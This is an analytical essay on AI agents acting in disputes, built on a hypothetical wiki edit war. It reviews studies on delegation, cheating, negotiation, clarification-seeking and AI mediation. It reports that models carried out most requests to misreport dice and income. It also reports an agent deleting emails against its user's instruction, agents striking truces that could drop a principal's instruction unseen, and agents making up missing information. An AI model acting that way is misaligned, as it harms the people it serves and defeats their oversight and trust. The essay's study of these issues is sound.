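De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, put people in a social dilemma (a prisoner's dilemma that can have more than two players) about driverless cars. Participants cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they imagined driving themselves. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect more selfishness.

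Their explanation is that the immediate reward for being selfish is less prominent to someone programming a car in advance. If so, the machine itself may not matter much. In another experiment, de Melo and colleagues found that people treated each other more fairly when they acted through machines, but also when they simply had to state beforehand what they would do in every possible situation (reported in Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*). Ruth might therefore be just as restrained if she decided on Sunday how to respond to Desmond's reverts and then carried out the plan by hand.

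Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran an experiment in which groups of six play a game to avoid a shared loss. Each player starts with 40 units of money and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, they all keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that they lose it. A fair share is 2 per round, and anyone who gives less is relying on the others to make up the difference.

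Of the 12 groups that played without agents, 8 reached the target. Of the 23 groups that used agents, 20 did. In 15 of those 23, people chose from five ready-made agents, and in the other 8 they set their agents' rules themselves. If delegation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in favour of delegation about one time in six.

Of the people who set their own agents' rules, about 41 per cent made agents that gave more when the others gave too little, and only 10 per cent made agents that rewarded generosity with generosity. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation helps by committing people to a rule, which keeps them from acting on revenge as well as temptation. In an edit war, a similarly forgiving agent would back off when the other side pushes. Wikipedia's date-unlinking bot came close, since it never returned to a page after somebody undid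 its edit.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger version with 460 people in groups of four. Each group had to raise 80 units or face a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. At those odds, cooperating is no better on average than giving up, because someone who gives a fair share of 20 keeps 20 for certain if the others do the same, and if nobody gives anything, each person has an even chance of keeping 40.

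People who delegated still contributed in more rounds than people who played in person, but their groups were less accurate at hitting the target. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, the delegating groups overshot in the first game, giving 92 units on average, but were no more likely to reach the target than groups playing in person. When players could also give 1 or 3, 91 per cent of the groups playing in person reached the target, significantly more than the groups with agents. An agent's owner has to foresee a shortfall that someone playing in person could correct in the next round.

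The groups then played a second, unannounced game, so Terrucha and colleagues could see how people reacted to the first result. Among groups limited to contributions of 0, 2 or 4, those that had played in person and lost because of free-riders gave up on the common pot, while people whose agents had failed tended to raise their contributions. Being a step removed may have made it easier to repair a failure than to resent it. However, nobody in this game disagreed about what the pot was for.

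### Getting what you didn't quite ask for

Delegation looks much worse in experiments on cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and ten sixes earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the rest told a machine how to report them. The first study, with 597 people, compared three ways of giving the machine its instructions:

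| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A person who cheats by writing a rule has to specify that a 1 becomes a 6, which is hard to do without noticing that it is a lie. Someone who turns the dial towards "maximize profit" can get the same lie without describing it. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the half who delegated were about as dishonest as those in the first study who had no choice.

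The drop from 95 to 75 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning ahead makes people behave better, because those who wrote rules also decided everything in advance. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected the drop. One possible reason for it is that the driverless cars' owners could help or harm each other, whereas a misreported die roll costs only the researchers who pay for it. Planning may make people consider others' interests only when the plan involves other people.

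In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human helper and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked the machine to cheat more. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people meant the machine to cheat slightly more, declaring 82.9 per cent of their income compared with 85.0 per cent for the human helper.

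The human and AI helpers differed much more than the requests they received. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. So even if delegating to a model doesn't change what Ruth wants, the model may replace a person who would have refused to do it.

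These models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding warnings also reduced cheating. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the dice and came at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty reduced cheating less, so someone who wants an agent to stay within limits probably has to state them.

Cheating at dice differs from fighting with another editor, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no social side. But people in disputes give vague instructions too. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to answer people itself, so the operator never had to decide what it should say to Shambaugh. If Ruth tells a language model to "keep these pages metric", she also avoids deciding how many times she is willing to undo Desmond's work.

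### Haggling by proxy

In a negotiation, unlike in the die-roll task, the other side can push back. Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for two AI agents, one to sell a used Toyota Camry and one to buy it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal was worth $4,000 to them together. At a price of $19,500, for example, the buyer gained $2,500 and the seller $1,500. If they failed to agree, neither gained anything. The agents bargained with agents instructed by other participants, and the researchers also had people haggle over the same car in person.

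The prices the agents reached varied at least as widely as those of people bargaining for themselves, even though every author had the same goal and could rehearse the negotiation as often as they liked. The authors' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, and the text of their instructions about 63 per cent. Better models made little difference.

Prices can spread more widely without disputes becoming fiercer. Suppose two sellers would have got 19,800 and 20,200 dollars by negotiating themselves, and their agents get 19,000 and 21,000. One seller is 800 dollars worse off, even though nobody has necessarily argued for longer.

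Delegation may also change who does well. *Agentic Interactions* reports that the gender and personality of the person who wrote an agent's instructions helped predict the agent's results, even though the agent had no information about either. Sometimes the effect was the opposite of the one seen in person. Felstiner and colleagues observed that social position affects who persists with a grievance. With agents, some of the advantage may go to people who write good instructions, who are not necessarily the people who were good at arguing.

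An agent can do well without being belligerent. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a contest in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, with more than 180,000 negotiations according to MIT Sloan. Agents that were positive, expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals and got more out of them. Long conversations more often ended without a deal, though length may not be the cause, since two sides that are far apart will both talk longer and fail more often. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three studies of negotiation or trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people are when they bargain directly.

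In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people should keep when an AI helps them trade. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth different amounts to different players. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the move a player had in mind, and a delegate made moves for the player, who could not veto them. All three used the same model.

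In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Groups with access to the delegate did about 8 percentage points better, while the adviser and the coach added less than 3. The 8-point gain is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help.

Roughly half the delegate's benefit went to people who hadn't used it, because its users made them better offers. People on their own tended to propose one-for-one swaps, which look fair, and often missed better trades. Even so, participants preferred the adviser. Likewise, 74 per cent of people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments with written instructions said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

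A delegate of this kind could help Ruth and Desmond find a trade if she cared most about the vegetable pages and he cared most about the lawns. If they both care about the same pages, there are far fewer trades to find.

### Hiring someone to fight, or not to

People handed their disputes to lawyers long before they could hand them to software, and lawyers have a reputation for making disputes worse. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argue that they can also make them better. In their example, Able and Baker are in court over how to divide 100 dollars, and each has some information that would hurt their own case. If one side hides it, the other has to spend 15 dollars to dig some of it out. After costs, Able and Baker receive these amounts, with Able's first:

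| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | 50 and 50 | 15 and 70 |
| Able hides | 70 and 15 | 35 and 35 |

Each side does better by hiding, whatever the other does, so both hide and get 35 instead of 50. A contract to cooperate won't easily fix this, because a judge often can't tell who has been obstructive.

But suppose some lawyers are known for disclosing everything. Both clients reveal their choice before the case begins, and a client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can still switch if the other side has chosen a combative one. This makes it safe to choose a cooperative lawyer, and if both clients do so, each gets 50. The lawyers keep cooperating because their reputation brings in clients, and an opposing lawyer will usually notice obstruction even if no court could prove it. Clients are also discouraged from changing lawyers midway because they would have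 to pay the new one to learn the case.

Relying on cooperative lawyers can fail in two ways. The lawyers may quietly prolong the case to earn more fees, or a client may be so valuable that a cooperative lawyer agrees to use unfair tactics. Gilson and Mnookin contrast commercial litigators, who have a reputation for growing more adversarial, with some elite family lawyers in California who cooperate. Gilson and Mnookin think that whether lawyers cooperate depends partly on the size of the local legal market, how it rewards lawyers and how complex the cases are.

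Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea on 86 Harvard law students, who chose agents to play ten rounds of a similar game for them. One agent always cooperated, one always fought, and one mixed the two as the student specified. When students simply chose an agent, 17.5 per cent took the cooperative one, compared with 76.1 per cent under Gilson and Mnookin's rules about disclosure and switching.

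Nine of those 35 students then faced a less cooperative agent, and all nine switched. That left 26 of the 46 students in this group, or 57 per cent, with a cooperative agent, still more than three times the share without the rules.

Using an agent seems to have made little difference by itself. Without the special rules, the students' agents cooperated in 39 per cent of moves. Croson and Mnookin compare this with an older ten-round experiment in which people played for themselves and cooperated 42 per cent of the time, although the payoffs differed.

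Software agents usually work without such rules. Ruth's promise that her agent will behave is a weak commitment, and so is a threat that it won't, because she can rewrite its instructions without the other side seeing. Wikipedia's bot approval process is closer to Gilson and Mnookin's scheme, because it makes each bot's task public before the bot runs. A company that sells agents has a reputation too, but this would help only if the company were known for how its agents treat the other side. If it charges by the filing or the message, it also earns more from a long dispute, like a lawyer who bills by the hour.

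### Blame, distance and a rule nobody shares

In experiments, people often use human delegates to avoid blame. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review studies in which one person decides how much money to give another. People who could appoint someone to decide for them tended to pick whoever gave the least, and some who would have been generous in person hid behind a delegate. In another study, where people could punish unfairness, delegation made little difference to how often the outcome was fair. Köbis and colleagues' dial may make avoiding blame even easier than a human delegate does, since nobody else has to hear the request.

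Distance from the opponent may matter as well. Once both sides have agents, Ruth deals with Desmond's script more often than with Desmond. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people behave less generously and feel less moral concern towards artificial agents than towards other people, although they trust agents about as much. One study that Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite found that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine. Their own participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people did. If Ruth expects the worst from Desmond's script, she may write an aggressive one of her own, and he may do the same for the same reason.

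The kinder and the harsher results can both be right, because delegation lets people do two things. They can decide how to behave before anyone has annoyed them, and they can leave the unpleasant details to somebody or something else. If Ruth writes a script that specifies what to do after each revert, she has to plan and look at what she is planning. If she gives a language model a goal and lets it work out the rest, she does much less of either. A twenty-line script can't accept a vague goal, so language models are riskier delegates in this respect. But specific rules don't guarantee good behaviour, since a quarter of the people who wrote them for the die rolls still cheated.

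Planning ahead may also help less in a real dispute than it did in these games. De Melo and colleagues suspect that people who program a machine fall back on social norms, such as fairness, and the players in their games presumably shared much the same norms. Ruth and Desmond are fighting because they disagree about the norm. After thinking it over calmly, Ruth may conclude that metric is right and that a person of principle would restore it every time. If she asks a chatbot to help with the instructions, it may well agree with her. *The New Pro Se* suggests that chatbots may do the same with people who have weak legal claims.

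Researchers could test this directly by recruiting pairs of people who really disagree about a rule. Half the pairs would enforce their versions by hand and half through agents, and anyone could stop when they got bored.

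## Should an agent raise a disputed rule instead of acting on it?

Unlike a twenty-line script that swaps units, a language model can detect that someone objects. Suppose Ruth tells one to keep the 400 pages metric, and on its first night it finds Desmond's rule on the style page, directly below hers. It can carry on, or it can tell Ruth about the dispute and then put the question to the wiki's other editors. Telling Ruth takes almost no effort. It is harder to decide whether the agent should hold back its edits until other people have answered.

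### The case for raising it

Ruth can only delegate powers that she has. She may edit any page on the wiki, but nobody has authorised her to decide the order of units for everyone, so her agent has no such authority either. This argument is weak against a single edit, because wikis depend on people who edit without asking. Wikipedia encourages its editors to be bold and to discuss a change once somebody has reverted it. Desmond can reject a bold edit made by hand with about as much effort as Ruth spent making it, so the edit works as a proposal. The argument gets stronger as the number of edits grows, because Desmond can't reject 400 overnight edits that easily unless he has an agent too.

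An agent that raises the question also doesn't have to pick a side. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good argument against an agent that refuses Ruth's job because it prefers inches, but not against one that reports the disagreement and leaves the decision to people.

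Large numbers of edits also change what people are arguing about. After a month with centimetres listed first, new contributors copy the format from existing pages, and somebody builds a spacing calculator that expects it. Desmond now has to argue for changing 400 pages, when before he only had to argue for leaving them alone. Opponents of Wikipedia's early date-unlinking scripts had the same problem. A single command might restore every page after one night, but after a month it would also erase Oona's corrections.

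Finally, an agent that keeps restoring its own version without alerting anyone hides the disagreement from the people who could resolve it. Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's changes to link text over a long period. Their edits were public, but few people read edit logs.

However, raising a dispute can also enlarge it. If the agent asks twenty editors who have never thought about inches, they may all soon have firm views. An agent can limit this by starting with the people who have already taken a side. A note to Desmond is much less likely to draw new people into the dispute than a poll of the whole wiki, and it may be enough.

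### The case for getting on with it

Ruth's agent is supposed to work for Ruth. A lawyer doesn't drop a claim because the other side disputes it, and an agent that stops whenever someone disagrees is serving that person instead of Ruth.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, makes loyalty central to the relationship. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty* that this law doesn't automatically cover AI agents, because it treats software as an instrument of the person using it. The companies behind the software probably don't owe users a duty of loyalty either, since an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. *Designing Loyalty* proposes that Congress impose this duty on those companies, requiring them to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task.

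The conflicts they worry about are between a user and a company, such as a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better ones. A duty like this would stop an agent from secretly favouring its developer, but it would not give Ruth any authority over Desmond. Human agents have to follow their principal's lawful instructions, but loyalty doesn't give them powers the principal lacks, so a lawyer can't write the judgment herself, however hard she argues her client's case.

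Loyalty also requires candour. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that human agents must disclose facts material to the relationship, and the existence of a second rule, written by a man in Ohio, is surely such a fact. Once Ruth knows about it, she may want to talk to him or find a better argument. The worst breach would be for the agent to give up her instruction in a deal she never hears about, and truces like those between Anthropic's agents carry that danger.

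A more practical objection is that answering many questions tires people. If the agent asks Ruth about each of the 400 pages and each answer takes half a minute, she will spend 200 minutes answering, and she will be clicking "yes" without reading long before the end. Genasci Smith and colleagues oppose a blanket requirement for human approval because it would defeat the purpose of having agents. They would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions and in sensitive fields such as financial services. But the 400 pages raise only one question about the order of units. An agent can avoid most of this fatigue by asking once per rule and recording what the answer covers.

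Waiting also favours whoever likes things as they are. Desmond is happy with the pages in inches, so he has no reason to hurry the discussion. But acting first favours whoever has the agent. A deadline reduces Desmond's advantage without giving it to Ruth. The agent could announce, for instance, that it will change ten pages next Sunday unless somebody gives a reason not to. If a page gives the wrong dilution for a weedkiller, the agent should correct it today, before any discussion.

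The last objection is that anyone could stall an agent by declaring a rule contested. Desmond could contest a different rule every Monday, or have software do it for him. The best defence is to limit what a challenge can achieve. It might pause the agent for one week, once, and only if the objector gives a reason that nobody has answered yet. Or it might stop the agent only on the page where somebody objects, so that an objector could easily protect one page but would struggle to block the whole job.

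Limits like these will sometimes cut short a serious objection from somebody who writes slowly or badly. But an unlimited veto would probably be worse, because people would soon switch to agents that act without asking.

### How many edits is a question worth?

Most of these arguments depend on how many edits the agent would make. Suppose one answer would cover *N* edits. Let *p* be the chance that the community would approve of them, *H* the time it takes to repair one wrong edit, and *A* the time it takes to ask. If the agent acts without asking, the expected repair time is *N* × (1 − *p*) × *H*. The agent should ask first when this is greater than *A*.

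Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of approval, repairing an edit takes one minute and asking takes 30 minutes. The expected repair time for a single edit is three seconds, so the agent should go ahead. For 10,000 edits it is 500 minutes, so the agent should ask first. But if asking starts a discussion that takes 20 people 30 minutes each, *A*, the time spent asking, rises to 600 minutes, and the agent should go ahead even with 10,000 edits.

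The number of edits above which the agent should ask is *A* / ((1 − *p*) × *H*). With *H* still at one minute, it comes to:

| Chance of approval | Asking takes 30 minutes | Asking takes 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 edits | 12,000 edits |
| 70% | 100 edits | 2,000 edits |
| 50% | 60 edits | 1,200 edits |

Ruth's job has 400 edits. If asking takes half an hour, her agent can go ahead when 95 per cent of the community agrees with the rule, but should ask when only 70 per cent does. If asking takes 10 hours, it should go ahead even when the community is evenly split.

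That last result looks wrong because the rule assumes that acting first avoids the discussion. Desmond will object anyway, so the 20 people will spend their 600 minutes either before or after the edits. Asking first then takes *A*, while acting first takes *A* plus the expected repair time, so asking takes less time however few edits there are. An agent that already knows of a live dispute usually saves nobody's time by acting first. The length of the discussion is a good reason to act first only if nobody would have complained, and even then some people may have stayed silent because they expected to lose.

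The rule also leaves out the time readers lose while the agent waits, which grows with the number of edits, as the repairs do. Suppose the change is good and a week's delay loses readers *B* minutes per page. Asking is then worthwhile when *N* × ((1 − *p*) × *H* − *p* × *B*) is greater than *A*. When *p* is 95 per cent, the expression in the outer brackets is zero if *B* is about 0.053 minutes, or three seconds. If readers lose more than that per page, asking is never worthwhile, no matter how many pages there are. Leaving a wrong weedkiller dilution in place for a week would easily lose them more than three seconds per page. Delaying a change to the order of the units almost certainly wouldn't, because a reader who wants centimetres only has to look inside the brackets.

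Expected repair time can also mislead. One answer covers all the edits, so they are either all acceptable or all wrong. For 10,000 edits, the average repair time is 500 minutes, but the actual outcome is either no repairs, with a 95 per cent chance, or 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours), with a 5 per cent chance. Ruth saves the half hour, while Oona may have to spend 167 hours on repairs, so Oona could reasonably want more caution than the average suggests.

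Some harms can't be repaired. If a wrong dilution kills somebody's roses, later edits won't bring them back, and an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. In such cases *H* has no sensible value, and even a small chance of being wrong may be reason enough to ask.

People may also be entitled to a say even when the answer looks obvious. Sensemaker needed only seconds to delete HagermanBot's notes, and a poll might well have supported the bot, but he objected to it signing his comments at all. Even if 95 per cent of the gardening wiki's editors would approve of changes to Oona's personal profile, she should still be the one to decide.

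The least reliable number in the rule is probably *p*, because the people who want to act are the ones estimating it. Ruth thinks she is right, and most of the gardeners she knows in Lyon use centimetres. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user is unlikely to correct her. If she estimates a 95 per cent chance of approval and the real chance is 70 per cent, the expected repair time is six times what she thinks. The wiki's history would give a better estimate. If editors reversed six of the last 20 bulk changes to style, the agent should start from 70 per cent.

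### How would an agent know?

An agent can look for a dispute in page histories, discussions and the instructions it comes across. In the histories, it should check whether anyone has undone this kind of change. If it compares only the order of the units, it will also catch the partial reverts that the studies of Wikipedia's bots missed. Reverts alone are still weak evidence, because they don't show what a dispute is about.

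Discussions give more evidence of a dispute, and a language model can read them. An argument about units on the style page is a clear sign if it is still open or ended without agreement. Two contradictory rules on the same page are an even clearer sign, as is a note from another agent with the opposite task. An agent whose work keeps disappearing should consider that someone else has different orders before it suspects sabotage, which the agents in Anthropic's turf war failed to do.

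The agent should also check who wrote the rule and when. If its principal is the rule's only author and added it last week, the rule is closer to a proposal than an established rule.

A detector that is too sensitive brings back the problem of fatigue. Suppose an agent comes across 100 rules, five of which people dispute. It catches four of the five but also flags ten of the 95 that nobody disputes. It then asks 14 questions, ten of them pointless, and people may start ignoring the other four as well. Ten pointless questions are easier to justify when each concerns thousands of edits rather than one, so the detector should be more sensitive on larger jobs.

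Even a very good detector would find only disputes that somebody has already voiced. It would miss the twenty editors who dislike inches but have never complained.

### Do agents ask when they should?

Researchers have mostly studied the easier problem of whether agents ask their own users about missing details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks in a simulated company. Their instructions left out information, and they had a tool for asking the user.

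| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The timing is as worrying as the low rates. If Ruth's agent worked steadily through the wiki and asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through, it would already have changed 172 pages. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better. Some missing details don't matter, so the ideal rate may be below 100 per cent.

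*AgentAbstain* (2026) deals with this last problem by pairing tasks where an agent should hold back with versions where it should act, so an agent can't do well by always asking. It also cites two earlier tests whose results agree with the low rates above. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten models consistently asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents that lacked a piece of information tended to make it up.

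One likely cause is training. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models learn mainly to answer questions and much less to judge when to ask one. Anthropic also notes that human organisations may spend a long time in meetings before they build anything, whereas passing on information takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it. An agent therefore has less to gain from talking first, although the people affected by the result may have much to gain.

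A disputed rule is harder to spot than a missing detail. In one example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification*, the agent questions the user after an action fails for lack of information. On the gardening wiki, nothing fails, because the software accepts both centimetres and inches. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests that make instructions unclear by removing words, such as "black" or "leather" from a shopping request, or the container from a household task, which leaves "put a mug somewhere". In these tests, the agent should flag the incomplete instructions and carry out the complete ones.

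Ruth's instruction is complete, so an agent could flag every mug without a container and still convert all 400 pages. The missing information is Desmond's opinion. Researchers could test whether agents raise such disputes by giving them complete instructions and planting an unresolved argument about the rule in half the cases. A good agent would raise the dispute in those cases and do the job in the rest.

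Telling an agent to ask doesn't guarantee that it will. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. In February 2026 she reported that it had deleted emails anyway. Limiting what an agent can do is safer than relying on its instructions. If the wiki's software lets Ruth's agent save drafts but not publish them, the agent can't skip the wait for approval.

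### What developers want from their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that when context is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed.

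The Spec also limits how far a model may second-guess its user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made a decision that it only predicts they will make. Ruth's agent could therefore warn her that she might regret starting a war with Desmond, but it couldn't quietly drop the job just because it expected her to.

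This guidance is about working out what the user wants, which Ruth has made clear. The parts about other people are more relevant to her case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should pay attention to the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant social and professional norms. The advice to follow norms helps little when people disagree about the norm. Newsroom America also mentions expanded guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which could help more. If the agent treated its changes to 400 pages as a side effect on everyone else, it would have a reason to announce them.

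However, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has moved the principle on side effects down to the level that users can explicitly override, so Ruth could apparently tell her agent not to make announcements. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus that it made no practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. The changed bank details seem to be one of these, since hardly anyone would want the agent to pay without checking. A model would learn more from an example in which reasonable people disagreed about the rule itself. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

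Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want and to weigh their immediate wishes against their longer-term interests. It also asks Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and to try to act in ways that people with very different views could accept. That last aim suits Ruth and Desmond better than an instruction to follow the norm, because it can still be applied when there are two norms.

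Anthropic wants agents to make important decisions without supervision but also to stop and defer to a human when things are ambiguous, and it admits that these goals are hard to combine. The constitution partly addresses this for long jobs. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before doing something destructive.

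### Between acting and stopping

An agent has less need to ask if it can easily reverse its work. Suppose Ruth's agent records every measurement it changes and can restore only those, leaving Oona's broad beans alone. If that takes ten minutes for the whole wiki, the expected repair time at 95 per cent approval is half a minute, even for 10,000 pages, so half an hour of asking is no longer worthwhile. But this works only if the people who object can undo the changes themselves. If only Ruth can, Desmond still has to persuade her or change the pages by hand. Undoing the changes also doesn't help a reader who has already copied something down.

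The agent could also link each edit to a discussion and explain how to object. This takes little effort and may reach people who never look at the style page. But Oona still gets 400 notices, and if people object, somebody has to undo the edits.

A trial batch limits the damage further. Suppose the agent changes 50 of the 10,000 pages, posts a notice and waits a week. At one minute per repair and a 5 per cent chance of disapproval, the trial risks an average of only 2.5 minutes of repairs. If somebody objects, the agent has found the dispute after changing only 50 pages. If nobody objects, the community may still disapprove, because those who would object may not have noticed the change or spoken up. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a disapproving community would object within the week. A quiet week then raises the chance of approval from 95 to about 98 per cent. Changing the other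 9,950 pages would still risk an average of about 205 minutes of repairs, well above the half hour it takes to ask. Even if the chance of an objection were 90 per cent, the average would be about 52 minutes. For a job this big, the agent should follow a quiet trial with a direct question.

Drafts are the best choice when the agent already knows that people disagree. It can prepare all the changes on a separate page without publishing them. The editors can then see what they are being asked to accept, and if they agree, the changes can go live within minutes. The inches stay until then, so the discussion needs a deadline because delay still favors Desmond.

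Ruth's agent doesn't need a trial to find out that Desmond objects. It can tell her about his rule, draft the 400 changes and post one question to both of them. While they argue, it can look for pages that give no metric distance and add one in brackets after the inches, a change neither of them has ever opposed.

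## How can a dispute be settled once it has been raised?

Ruth's agent can post a question about units in a second, but people may take years to answer one. In the early 2000s, Americans began to object to the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Patients and experts argued over the trade-offs in public consultations, which led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

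Software might help people settle a dispute faster by drafting statements they can agree on or by bargaining on their behalf. If they can't agree, they may still be able to make the dispute less harmful or accept having two rules.

### Drafting common ground

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator built by Google DeepMind. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

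1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
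5. The machine revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

The simulated election contributed more to the machine's success than any other part. Suppose five gardeners must choose among three drafts: metric first everywhere, inches first everywhere, or keep each page's current order. Ruth and a friend rank metric first and inches last, while Desmond and a friend do the reverse. Oona ranks keeping the current order first and metric second. If people voted only for their favourite, the metric and inches drafts would tie with two votes each. The Schulze method, one of the voting rules suited to the machine, compares drafts two at a time. Three gardeners prefer keeping the current order to putting metric first, and a different three prefer it to putting inches first, so it wins.

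Tessler and Bakker's team tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus by writing a statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators.

People's opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. However, opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI. Even with the machine, people reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds.

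In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. The machine gave minority opinions 29 per cent of the weight in its first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so it didn't simply side with the majority.

The closest thing to a field trial was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, held in April and May 2023. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on about five of the nine questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and had no decision to make, so it doesn't show whether people would keep to a statement if doing so meant giving something up.

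People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on a rule. Tessler and Bakker's team point out that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes what they still disagree about. The five gardeners might all sign a statement asking for both units on every page, but Ruth's agent would still have no rule for which to put first.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views, and that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. The machine also doesn't supply or check facts, so a group could unanimously agree on the wrong dilution for a weedkiller. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes separate systems to fill this gap. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study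 in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it.

Still, the method could make it much easier for an agent to ask before acting. A round takes about 15 minutes, so five people spend 75 minutes in total, compared with 600 for the 20-person discussion in the earlier example. At a 70 per cent chance of approval, the number of edits at which an agent has reason to ask first would fall from 2,000 to 250. The time saving comes mostly from having fewer people in the discussion, and the other editors may not accept what five of them decide. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that if everyone joined, they would all still have to read, write and come back. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people, which would hand the dispute back to agents.

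The Habermas Machine therefore seems better suited to a group that has to write a common rule and has room for compromise than to two people who already know exactly what they disagree about.

### Letting the agents bargain

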